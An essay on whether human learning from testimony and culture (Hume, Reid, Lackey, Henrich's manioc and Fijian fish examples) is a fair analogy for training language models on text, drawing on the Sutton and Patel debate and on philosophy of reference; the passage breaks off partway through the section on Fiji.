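# Human learning from testimony and culture as an analogy for training language models on text

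## The dispute over whether people learn as language models do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by predicting text that people have written. People acquire most of what they know from other people's words, and only a little from their own observation. Some defenders of language models conclude that training on text is a legitimate way to learn about the world. Critics answer that what people say is worth believing only because people check it against the world, which a program that predicts text does not do.

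In September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel discussed the comparison with Richard Sutton in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*. Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, and he won the 2024 Turing Award. He said language models mimic people and do not work out for themselves what to do. Patel replied that people mimic too, because children copy the sounds adults make, then their words, and later their skills. Sutton rejected almost all of this. He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone giving them examples of how to do so. Animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, he said, and there is no basic process called imitation in psychology. He dismissed school as a late and peculiar exception, since squirrels learn all about the world without it.

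Patel then brought up Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Someone who wants to live on seal in the Arctic has to make the bait, find the animal, kill it and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat. No one could reason out the whole procedure alone, so the young have to copy their elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton agreed, but he called this copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". The two men disagreed mainly about how much copying explains. Patel wanted to understand moon landings and semiconductors, which no other animal has achieved. Sutton thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a human.

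His more serious criticism was that language models have no ground truth, so there is no right thing for them to say. Judging this criticism requires a clearer idea of what people and language models each receive as input.

### Testimony, pretraining and ground truth

In philosophy, testimony means any telling, spoken or written, from which someone else can form a belief. Nobody remembers their own birth, so people learn the date from their parents and from a birth certificate, which is also testimony. Few people have been to Antarctica, and the rest believe it exists because explorers, mapmakers and teachers say so. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, adds beliefs that feel less dependent on other people's word, such as that the earth is round or that people think with their brains. Even a scientist at the bench relies on testimony when she trusts the labels on her chemicals.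 Each of these beliefs depends on a chain of testimony, the series of tellings that links the hearer to whoever first observed or worked out the fact.

A language model meets the same sort of material in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The task is next-token prediction: given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The document itself settles which one did follow. If the model gave that token probability p, its loss at that point is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

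loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token | all the tokens before it)

After each batch of text an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, in whatever direction lowers this average.

If each word in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is one token, a model might give "capital" a probability of 0.01 after "The", and then give "of" 0.9, "Australia" 0.02, "is" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.5. With natural logarithms, the five losses are 4.61, 0.11, 3.91, 0.51 and 0.69, and their average is 1.97. Most of this loss is unavoidable, since a sentence that begins with "The" can continue in many ways. But a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital can lower its loss by giving the last word a probability closer to 1, which is why a task about text can reward learning about the world. If the writer had mistakenly put "Sydney", and the model gave that word 0.3, the loss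 on the last word would be 1.20. Training would then make "Sydney" more probable, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the written word, not on whether the sentence is true.

The formula leaves out ground truth, which is the outcome in the world, or in a formal system such as mathematics, against which someone can test a claim. For a weather forecast, it is tomorrow's weather, and for a proof, it is whether each line follows from the lines before. Checking a claim means comparing it with ground truth, which can take far more work than making the claim. In a short note on verification, Sutton (2001) gave the example of a book on a table. Anyone can state in a few words that the book is there, but even a partial account of what would confirm it, such as the sights and touches involved in picking the book up, is very complicated.

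A reinforcement learning system learns from such outcomes. It acts, receives a score for the result (the reward), and changes so as to score higher. A chess program can try a move that no human has recommended and judge it by the games it then wins or loses. Sutton generalises from this in his lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, where he calls experience an agent's only access to the world. He contrasts it with the "special training data" of supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right output for each example. He told Patel that an agent's knowledge is a set of statements about its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, which it can test against what happens next.

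Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Sutton objected that a language model makes no real prediction of what will happen in a conversation, because nothing that happens will change it. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly that kind of process, a guess followed by an adjustment. He was describing pretraining, while Sutton was describing a finished model in use, whose weights no longer change. Patel was right that every guess in pretraining is checked against a definite outcome, but that outcome is a fact about a document. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response, and Patel conceded this in a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

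### The argument from testimony and the objection to it

The defenders' case is easier to assess when one writes it out:

1. Most of what a person knows, that person learned from other people's words.
2. What people learn in this way is still knowledge.
3. Pretraining is learning from the same material, other people's words.
4. Therefore, pretraining can yield knowledge of the world.

The argument is not valid as it stands. It needs a further premise, which defenders tend to leave unstated. This transfer premise is that whatever makes words a source of knowledge for a human hearer also makes them a source of knowledge for a program that learns to predict them. Premise 1 is not logically necessary, but it makes disagreement harder, because anyone who rejects beliefs merely because they are secondhand must give up nearly everything that anyone knows about history, medicine or geography.

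Sutton's remarks about infants and squirrels bear on premise 1. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he conceded that transmission from others is "extremely important", but held that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, compared with seeing, walking and finding out how the world works. He put the skilled use of language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, but offered no measurement to support the figure. (He has a financial interest in the dispute, since he and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, and he had talked to his hosts about investment that day.) Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowing how to walk counts, a large share of human knowledge is firsthand. Lipton's examples seem to me more than enough to support the premise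 if it covers only facts that a person can state. Nobody expects a text predictor to walk, so the defender loses little by restricting the premise in this way.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 2. Philosophers disagree about how people gain knowledge from what they are told, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), both sides broadly agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only one that could give people as much knowledge as they think they have.

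Premise 3 draws more criticism, though some of it doesn't bear on the premise. Sutton pointed out in 2026 that when a teacher says the capital of France is Paris, the pupil hears a sound and still has to find the muscle movements that will produce it. A language model in pretraining is given the exact output it should have produced. This is a real difference in how the two learn, but premise 3 concerns the material, and a pupil who mispronounces "Paris" has learned the same fact about France. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, a survey by Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), takes a middle position. It calls next-token prediction "arguably" a form of imitative learning, but lists ways it falls short of a child's learning. A child who truly imitates also works out what the adult was trying to do, whereas a model may only reproduce the result. A child also learns among people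 who respond to it, and needs much less language. By the survey's estimates, the early model GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion tokens, while an average twelve-year-old has had roughly 100 million words. These differences make the learners less alike, but they don't show that the model learns nothing true.

The main objection is to the transfer premise and leaves the three numbered premises unchallenged. Human testimony is reliable, the critic says, because humans check it. Hunters who follow bad advice go hungry, and travellers who follow a wrong map end up in the wrong place. A learner from text never acts on the advice, so it cannot find out that the advice was bad. Sutton held a version of this view in November 2001, when he proposed in *Verification, The Key to AI* that a machine's power to build up knowledge and keep it correct is limited by its power to check that knowledge without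 human help. He was criticising databases of common sense that people typed in by hand. Such a database may contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but the machine has no way to find out whether they do. People therefore have to catch the errors, and he inferred that nobody could build a really large system this way, because it would outgrow people's ability to monitor it.

Sutton was wrong about size, or at least language models have grown far past anything a team of editors could read through. He has changed his mind very little about upkeep. In 2026 he said that the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people worked on the model after pretraining and then froze it. He objects to learning from text when nothing tests the output, which does not rule out every system that contains a language model. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says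 pure generative AI can't do real science*, he credited AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes software, with true discovery, because a proof checker or a run of the program evaluates what they produce.

Even in this narrower form, the objection is ambiguous about who has to do the checking. Hearers cannot be required to check every claim themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that most people lack the time and resources to confirm what they hear about history, medicine or biology, so under that rule they would know next to nothing. If it is enough for somebody along the chain of testimony to have checked, the objection no longer distinguishes models from human readers, because the text that reaches both has passed through the same hands. The critic therefore needs a middle position, in which a hearer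 checks occasionally, or could, and changes her mind when the evidence contradicts what she was told. If a friend says that he has a new puppy, she can go to his house and see, and a few checks of that kind give her some idea of how far to trust him about pets. A model in pretraining makes no such checks. The two sides disagree about whether a learner needs to make them or can rely on those that other people have made.

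### Three claims that are easy to run together

Much of the argument is confused because "language models learn about the world from text" can mean that text contains knowledge, that a text predictor can extract it, or that the predictor can tell true from false.

Both sides agree that text contains knowledge. Sutton himself described language models to Patel as a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), a paper on how such models' abilities compare with children's, classes them with writing, print, libraries and internet search as technologies for passing on what people already know. One can accept that description and still doubt that the models understand what they pass on.

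Whether prediction can extract the knowledge is an empirical question, and some of the evidence suggests that it can. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites work that recovered latent knowledge of materials science from a word-embedding model, a much simpler program that represents each word by a list of numbers derived from the words that appear near it. Stronger evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the position on the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predicted moves changed. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, accepts this result but points out that the list of moves in Othello completely determines the state of the board, while few documents determine the state of the world in that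 way. Extraction is therefore possible, but its extent will vary with what the text records.

A model's success at extracting information from text does not show that it can tell true from false. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the models as reliable transmitters, whose output is as good as the data behind it. But a reliable transmitter passes on bad data as accurately as good data. Reynolds gives the example of a model trained on dense propaganda, which would inherit the marks of a long history of corrections made for party discipline or persuasive success. A model trained on the literature of a measuring science would also inherit corrections, but ones that people made by checking against the thing they were measuring. He argues that neither model can respond to an error that arises after training unless some live route, such as a search, an instrument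 or a human reviewer, brings the discrepancy to it.

Both Patel and Sutton conflated these claims in the podcast. Patel inferred from the models' evident competence that they have very robust world models, which is at most a point about extraction. Sutton went the other way, inferring from the absence of ground truth that pretraining cannot supply even prior knowledge, an initial belief for later experience to correct. That does not follow on the ordinary meaning of "knowledge", since a child who has heard about Antarctica from a good teacher knows that it exists, despite having no means of checking. It does follow if knowledge consists, as Sutton holds, of statements that the learner can test against its own experience. But a defender who counts the child's belief as knowledge has no reason to accept that definition.

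## How a hearer comes to know something by being told

Most philosophers would say that a child who hears about Antarctica from a good teacher knows that it exists. They disagree about why, and especially about what she needs besides the teacher's word. If she needs evidence that the teacher is reliable, a program that learns from text would struggle to meet the same requirement, because its only evidence would be more text. If she may believe what she hears until something counts against it, the program seems, at least at first, more able to gain knowledge in the same way.

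### Hume's demand for evidence

The demanding view goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he started from the principle that nobody can discover a connection between two things just by thinking about them. People learn from repeated experience that fire burns, and Hume thought they must learn to trust reports the same way. A hearer may infer from a report of rain that it rained, but only because she has found that reports usually match the facts. He granted that people by nature remember fairly well, mostly incline towards the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. But he held that people know even this from experience, and that without that experience they would have no reason to trust anyone's word.

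A hearer whose trust rests on a record should adjust her trust to fit that record. Hume's rough method is to count the cases on each side and subtract the smaller number from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave her in doubt, while a hundred against one leave her fairly confident. She should be less confident when witnesses are few, contradict each other, stand to gain from what they affirm, or speak either hesitantly or too vehemently. She should also be less confident when the reported fact is unlike anything she has experienced. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he reasoned well, since he had never lived anywhere cold enough for water to freeze. A hearer who follows this method can therefore hold reasonable beliefs that are false, and if her experience is narrow, she will reject some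 accurate reports.

Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she meets two conditions. She must have positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony is reliable. She must also have no undefeated defeater, which is an unanswered reason to think that what the speaker said is false or probably false. A global reductionist requires the positive reasons to show that testimony in general is reliable.

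C. A. J. Coady pressed the best-known objection in his book *Testimony* (1992). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a hearer who asks Bill to confirm something Alice told her. Bill's agreement helps only if Bill is reliable, so the hearer asks Carly about him. To confirm Carly, she must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or find a fourth person, which only postpones the problem. She could look for herself, but nobody has time to check more than a small fraction of what they hear, and much of that checking also depends on testimony. A traveller can check a map by finding Leeds where the map shows it, but she relies on a sign to know that the place is Leeds.

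Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, added that testimony is too varied to have a useful overall reliability. People are more reliable about which music they like than about politics, so an average over both is little help in judging either. Some reductionists, including Lipton, argue that a hearer can infer that a report is true when its truth best explains why the speaker made it. This works for a single report from a speaker whose motives are obvious. It's less clear how it could justify trusting testimony as a whole, since most of what anyone knows about the motives of people in distant places and past centuries also comes from testimony.

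### Trust by default

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that if trust in what others say came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grow, but it is strongest in childhood and experience limits it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). Reid concluded that nature equips people to tell the truth, to believe one another, and to sense when a speaker does not deserve belief. On this view, trust in speakers resembles trust in the senses, since people believe what they see without first proving that their eyes work. Reid did notice that believing a speaker, unlike believing one's eyes, involves relying on a person's authority.

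Coady and Tyler Burge are the best-known modern defenders of this view, which philosophers call anti-reductionism or non-reductionism. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe a speaker unless she acquires a defeater, meaning a reason for doubt. Coady argues that nobody could understand a people's reports without taking many of them to be true. If so, nobody could discover that testimony is generally worthless, though Hume's view seems to allow such a discovery. Burge argues in "Content Preservation" (1993) that a hearer has a reason to accept an intelligible message presented as true even if she knows nothing about the speaker. He distinguishes entitlement, which a hearer can have without knowing it, from justification, which she must be aware of. On this distinction, small children can be entitled to believe their parents even though they could hardly explain why they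 do.

One worry about default trust is that it permits gullibility. Someone who reads an anonymous blog may have no reason either to doubt it or to believe it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a notebook that aliens drop in front of a passer-by. It seems to be in English, and it records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The passer-by has no reason to doubt it, but she also has no reason to think that the marks really are English or that the writer was not joking. Lackey concludes that she would be wrong to believe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers might disagree. Green (2006) offers a parallel case in perception, where a person suddenly finds herself in a strange place and seems to see objects through a window. For all she knows, the window is a screen that shows a magnified picture of something far away. On this parallel,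 if she may believe her eyes, the passer-by may believe the notebook. But anyone who denies that the passer-by may believe the notebook can also deny that this person may believe her eyes.

Fricker's paper "Against Gullibility" (1994) takes a position between the two camps. She requires the hearer to monitor the particular speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, but not to have evidence about testimony in general. This avoids Coady's regress, because someone who has known a friend for years has seen for herself how often he is right. The view has trouble with strangers. A visitor to a foreign city who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him or about how honestly people there answer such questions. Some philosophers also cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at spotting falsehoods, which would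 make monitoring of little use, though others dispute the evidence.

Young children are a harder case. A three-year-old learns from her parents when her birthday is and which animals live in Africa, and it would be odd to deny that she knows these things. But she hasn't lived long enough to confirm many of her parents' reports, so she has no independent evidence that they are reliable. This objection applies equally to Hume and Fricker. In a 1995 paper, Fricker responded by requiring positive reasons only of adults and letting children in the developmental phase believe by default. That is a large concession, because adults judge speakers partly by beliefs they took in during that phase.

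Goldberg and Henderson (2005) argued that a defender of default trust can also require hearers to be sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their remaining disagreement with Fricker appears at first glance to be about a label. The label matters little for a text predictor, because both views require an adult hearer to be able to notice a reason for doubt and respond to it.

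### Where a chain of testimony has to start

Even an alert hearer learns nothing from a speaker who is guessing. Many philosophers have concluded that testimony can only pass on knowledge that somebody already has. According to this transmission view, a hearer who believes a knowledgeable speaker, and has no undefeated defeater, comes to know what the speaker knows, but she cannot come to know it from a speaker who doesn't. If so, every chain of testimony must start with somebody who knows by other means, such as seeing or proving, because each speaker must know and the chain is finite. Supporters compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember a fact that she never knew.

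Lackey's best-known counterexample is a schoolteacher, Stella. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, but she is a creationist and does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, so she does not know it. In a biology lesson she tells her fourth-grade pupils that this happened, and they believe her. Lackey holds that the pupils know it although their teacher does not. If Lackey is right, the pupils need Stella's statements to be reliable, whatever she believes. Her statements are reliable because she repeats the textbooks faithfully.

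Another of Lackey's cases suggests that a hearer can come to know something that nobody earlier in the chain knew. Stella's case doesn't show this, because her textbooks go back to biologists who did know, so a defender of transmission can still say that somebody earlier in the chain must know, even if the latest speaker doesn't. In the other case, an eye doctor tells Persia, wrongly, that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia had good reason to distrust her eyes, so on Lackey's view she didn't know that there was a badger. Fred has never heard of the drops and does seem to know. Persia's eyes were in fact working normally, which suggests that a chain needs a dependable connection to the fact at its start and dependable repetition after that.

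Persia's badger is also a problem for Burge, who thinks that a hearer inherits the speaker's evidence. If one mathematician proves a theorem and tells another, the second one's belief rests on the first one's proof, even if he has never seen it. This view would suit a learner from text, since texts often give a conclusion without its grounds. But Persia's total evidence counted against the badger, so Fred can't have got his justification from it. The view also fails when a hearer has several sources. Suppose one detective has excellent evidence that Steph, acting alone, stole the curry from a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each says only that there was exactly one thief. A customer who hears both has good reason to believe them. If she had inherited their evidence, it would conflict, and she would have no such reason. A model trained on thousands of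 documents about the same subject is in much the same position as her.

Stella's case supports treating a language model as a link in a chain, since a model with no beliefs at all could do her job if its statements followed a good textbook closely enough. Lackey herself wouldn't call the result testimony, because she reserves the word for what comes from persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this restriction is the common view and traces it to three assumptions about a testifier: that he intends to tell, that he can bear responsibility for what he says, and that a hearer can trust him, not merely rely on him. The restriction makes very little difference to what hearers can learn. Freiman cites Fricker's example of automated announcements at a railway station, which depend on someone at the railway to supply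 the right times. Fricker calls them fake testimony, but grants that a passenger who finds out that the speaker is a machine still has the same basis for believing what she hears.

The argument from testimony, however, needs the model to resemble Stella's pupils, who come to know something, and a faithful teacher is not enough to give a pupil knowledge. Lackey shows this with Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but would have done so even if he had massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking. Lackey denies that Quinn knows, even though Kevin does know and Quinn has no reason to doubt him. A hearer knows what she is told only if contrary evidence could change her mind.

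### Accepting a report and learning to speak

John McDowell opens his essay "Knowledge by Hearsay" (1993) by distinguishing two ways language matters to knowledge. A person can come to know something by understanding and accepting what somebody tells her. And a child learning her first language inherits a conception of the world with it. As she learns to talk about people and days, she picks up that other people have names and that yesterday is over, without anyone telling her so.

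Pretraining is closer to the child's case. A model starts with random weights, so it can't understand a report and has no beliefs to compare it with. The same adjustments that teach it to put a singular verb after a singular noun also teach it to predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". It never understands the sentence first and then decides whether to accept it. A finished model is a better parallel for someone deciding whether to accept a particular report, since it can read a news story that a user pastes in and point out that the story contradicts an earlier one.

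If this is right, the accounts of Hume, Coady and Fricker do not fit pretraining well, because they describe a hearer who understands a report and then has, or lacks, a right to believe it. A defender of the analogy can reply that nobody expects a child to vet the conception of the world that comes with her mother tongue, so we should not expect it of a model. The reply has some force, but the child has two advantages. She learns words in the presence of the things they stand for, from people who correct her when she calls a cow a dog. And on Fricker's view her exemption is temporary, since she grows into an adult who needs reasons and can re-examine what she absorbed. Pretraining also revises what a model learned early on, but only to fit further text.

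### A text predictor as a hearer

If we apply the conditions to pretraining anyway, the model plainly fails Hume's. It can find that reports agree, for instance that an account of wet streets tends to follow a forecast of rain. But the account of wet streets is also testimony, and reductionists rule out evidence that ultimately depends on testimony. If every newspaper printed the same falsehoods, the model would find the same agreement. Reynolds points out that agreement between independent witnesses confirms more than agreement that comes from a common source, and a learner who has only the documents often can't tell which it has. People fail Hume's global test too, so the failure alone doesn't distinguish the model from them. The difference is that people can observe some things for themselves, while a model in pretraining can't observe anything.

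Default trust gives a hearer a presumptive right to believe what a speaker says without evidence about that speaker. A language model therefore doesn't need such evidence, but it does need to believe what it is told, and next-token prediction doesn't require belief. Someone could learn to predict a liar's every word without believing any of them. A model trained on astronomy textbooks and flat-earth pamphlets lowers its loss by continuing each in its own manner, which hardly amounts to believing both. The formula for the loss doesn't settle whether the model believes any of what it can predict, so a defender of the model has to show that it treats some of this material as true, for example by relying on it to answer questions in quite different settings.

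The model does better on sensitivity to contrary evidence. If one document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and a thousand others give Canberra, training will mostly push the model toward Canberra. Unlike Quinn, the model does not accept any author's claims unconditionally. Like him, though, it is unresponsive to some evidence, because pretraining can change it only through evidence that somebody has put into a document.

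The analogy holds only partly for monitoring. Several of the warning signs on Hume's list, such as contradiction and vehement language, do appear in text, and a predictor can use them because cranks and careful reporters write differently. But they help it predict what a crank will write next, whether or not it is true. Reynolds also predicts that text-trained models will preserve the general patterns of testimony more consistently than the identity of a source or the history of a claim. Fricker's hearer would need those details to know whom she was monitoring.

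On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something invites her to trust him, and this personal guarantee, rather than any evidence, justifies her belief. This would exclude a language model outright, because nobody who wrote a training document was giving it a guarantee. Lackey objects with the case of Evelyn, an eavesdropper who overhears a man tell his friend that the ice cream shop is open. Evelyn knows as much about the speaker as the friend does and is as good a judge of what people say, so it is hard to see why her belief should be any less justified. If she can learn from words meant for someone else, the model is not excluded merely because nobody wrote for it.

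Reynolds concludes that a text-trained model inherits the products of testimony but lacks the standing of a normal hearer, who trusts a speaker under shared norms. That description seems fair, though it depends on the words still meaning something when the model uses them.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A pupil who learns something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano has to be able to think and talk about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider whether the name "Peano" in a model's output refers to him at all. The reason for doubt is that the model receives nothing but strings of symbols, and the way in which symbols are arranged does not determine what they stand for. (Whether anyone can understand a word without sensory experience of the thing is a further question.)

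Mandelkern and Linzen compare two cases: ants at a picnic trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has therefore said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano would be true of Gödel instead, and he couldn't tell the two men apart, but his word would still refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism about reference, the view, defended by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that reference can depend on a word's history in a community, regardless of what the speaker knows. Luke's use of "Peano" traces back through the article to Peano. Similarly,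 someone who can't tell elms from beeches says something false if she calls an elm a beech, because her word refers to whatever the experts use it for.

A model that trains on Luke's article receives the same word with the same history. Its inputs are, in Mandelkern and Linzen's words, "forms with particular histories of referential use", so the objection that it receives only bare symbols fails. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, and the main reason to deny that it does is that a speaker may need certain intentions. Requiring speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs would be too strict, since Luke would then be talking about Gödel. Requiring explicit thoughts about a speech community would also be too strict, since children refer without having any. The remaining candidate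 is an implicit intention to use the word as the community does, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that Putnam himself made such intentions a prerequisite for belonging to a linguistic community.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models cannot have the intention needed to borrow a name. They start from Kripke's condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. They accept that the intention can be implicit. A reader like Luke has it because he acquired a concept of Peano from the article, and that concept explains how he uses the name. A model, they say, has no such concept.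 It is trained only to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside the model determines which of the two it means.

The point about "bat" is weak. It is true of the vector with which a model first represents a token, but each later layer recalculates that vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about a cave ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about a cricket match. The argument from training is better, but the task a network is trained on is not enough to show what the trained network contains. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, yet it came to represent the board. This doesn't show that any model has intentions, but it does show that nobody can rule them out just by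 describing the training task.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn exactly the same weights as a model trained on ours. They use this case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's words get their meaning from its training text, somewhat as a photocopy's words get theirs from the original. The objection would have little force against an externalist, who expects such cases. In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, another planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to different liquids. If that is possible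 for people, two models with identical weights could also refer to different things.

Some philosophers doubt that meaning requires intentions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws on Ruth Millikan, for whom a word's meaning depends on its history of reproduction, and on Gareth Evans, for whom a name's meaning lies partly in a practice shared by a community. Communicative intentions may then be one source of meaning, present in people but not in models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if Millikan's theory is true of models, it leaves open whether they use words intentionally, and so cannot justify attributing mental properties to them. That is correct, but one can hold that a model's output is meaningful without claiming that the model has a mind. The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Hattiangadi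 and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from what models produce. On their view, readers supply the meaning themselves by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words.

Even if a model's words refer, the model may know nothing, just as Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him. Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates with the outside only by text on a screen. They presume most people would say that he has joined the speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. Reynolds accepts that Izzy's words may refer, but points out that Izzy can learn only from testimony and what he infers from it. He will keep any error that never comes up on the screen and that he can't work out for himself. Izzy is still better placed than a model in pretraining, because when two of his correspondents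 disagree about Peano, he can ask each of them how they know.

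## How cultures build up knowledge that no member has tested

Anthropologists have described practices that work, often very well, even though the people who follow them can't give the right reason for them, and perhaps nobody ever could. These practices seem to have started without anyone who saw the relevant fact or worked it out, whereas the view that testimony only passes knowledge on requires every chain of testimony to start with such a person. If a community can hold reliable beliefs that none of its members has checked, the lack of checking in pretraining may matter less than critics suppose.

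### How small changes accumulate

In cumulative culture, skills, tools and beliefs build up over generations until they exceed anything one person could have invented. For this to happen, people must do things in slightly different ways, through mistakes, accidents or deliberate experiment, and learners must be selective about whom they copy. Suppose one bowmaker in twenty happens to use a stiffer wood and brings home more meat. If young men copy the hunters who bring home the most, the stiffer wood will spread, and the next lucky change will start from the better bow. After enough rounds, the village has an excellent bow, even if nobody understands why the wood works. The young men may also have copied things that don't affect hunting, such as the good hunters' haircuts.

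Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, describe a sensible learner who first learns what she can from her family, who are close at hand and have an interest in her doing well. She then revises what she learned by copying people outside the family who seem more skilled, healthier or more respected. Copying parents alone would rarely be enough, because each generation's mistakes would accumulate. But in the formal models, a practice can stay near its best even if only a small fraction of learners copy the successful. Many learners also copy the majority, which protects good practices from stray errors but is just as effective at preserving bad ones.

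### Manioc and the sceptical cook

Henrich's best-known example, from *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. Some varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly these varieties, although milder ones are available. According to the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Amazonian cooks make the roots safe by scraping, grating, soaking and boiling them, then letting them stand for two days. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the amount of cyanide fell at each stage they measured, until almost none was left.

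A cook can notice that the first steps remove the bitter taste and prevent the violent sickness that follows a meal of untreated cassava. But a little cyanide remains after boiling, and its effects take years to appear. *Chronic poisoning by hydrogen cyanide in cassava and its prevention* (2002) links poorly processed cassava in Africa to konzo, a nerve disease that impairs movement, and reports that goitre, a swelling of the neck, is common where the diet also lacks protein and iodine.

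Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to drop any step that seems unnecessary. She boils the manioc, finds that it no longer tastes bitter, serves it without the two-day wait, and nobody falls ill that night or that month. Her evidence suggests that the wait is useless. If someone in the family develops a swollen neck years later, she has little reason to suspect the bread, since swelling has other causes and she has no comparison group. A neighbour who never questioned the custom would do better. Checking normally improves a hearer's beliefs, but here it makes them worse because her test can't detect harm that takes years to appear.

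The custom's success also hides the evidence. In *Factfulness*, the physician Hans Rosling described an outbreak of paralysis he investigated in 1981. Everyone in the area had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, and nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. After a terrible harvest, the government paid record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

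Henrich concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own intuitions and experience. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that manioc supports this. They point out that the laborious steps have obvious benefits, while the last step involves only waiting. They emailed Dufour to ask whether a cook would notice any difference from the wait. She replied that it gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman makes her bread. Henrich's sceptical mother could then keep the wait for the sake of the bread, without knowing that it makes the bread safer. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans might like the sour taste only because they grew up with it, and they suggest testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

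I think their objection works against the claim that cooks copy blindly. It doesn't refute the other half of Henrich's example, because a cook who waits for the flavour still protects her family from a danger she may know nothing about. But if cooks wait for the flavour, it's less clear that cultural selection produced the protection, since they could have settled on the safer bread just because it tasted better.

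### Fish that Fijian women avoid

The manioc case has no record of who learned what from whom. Henrich and Henrich collected such a record in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a marine microorganism and accumulate in large predators. The toxins can harm a foetus and pass to an infant in breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent remembered at least one episode of fish poisoning.

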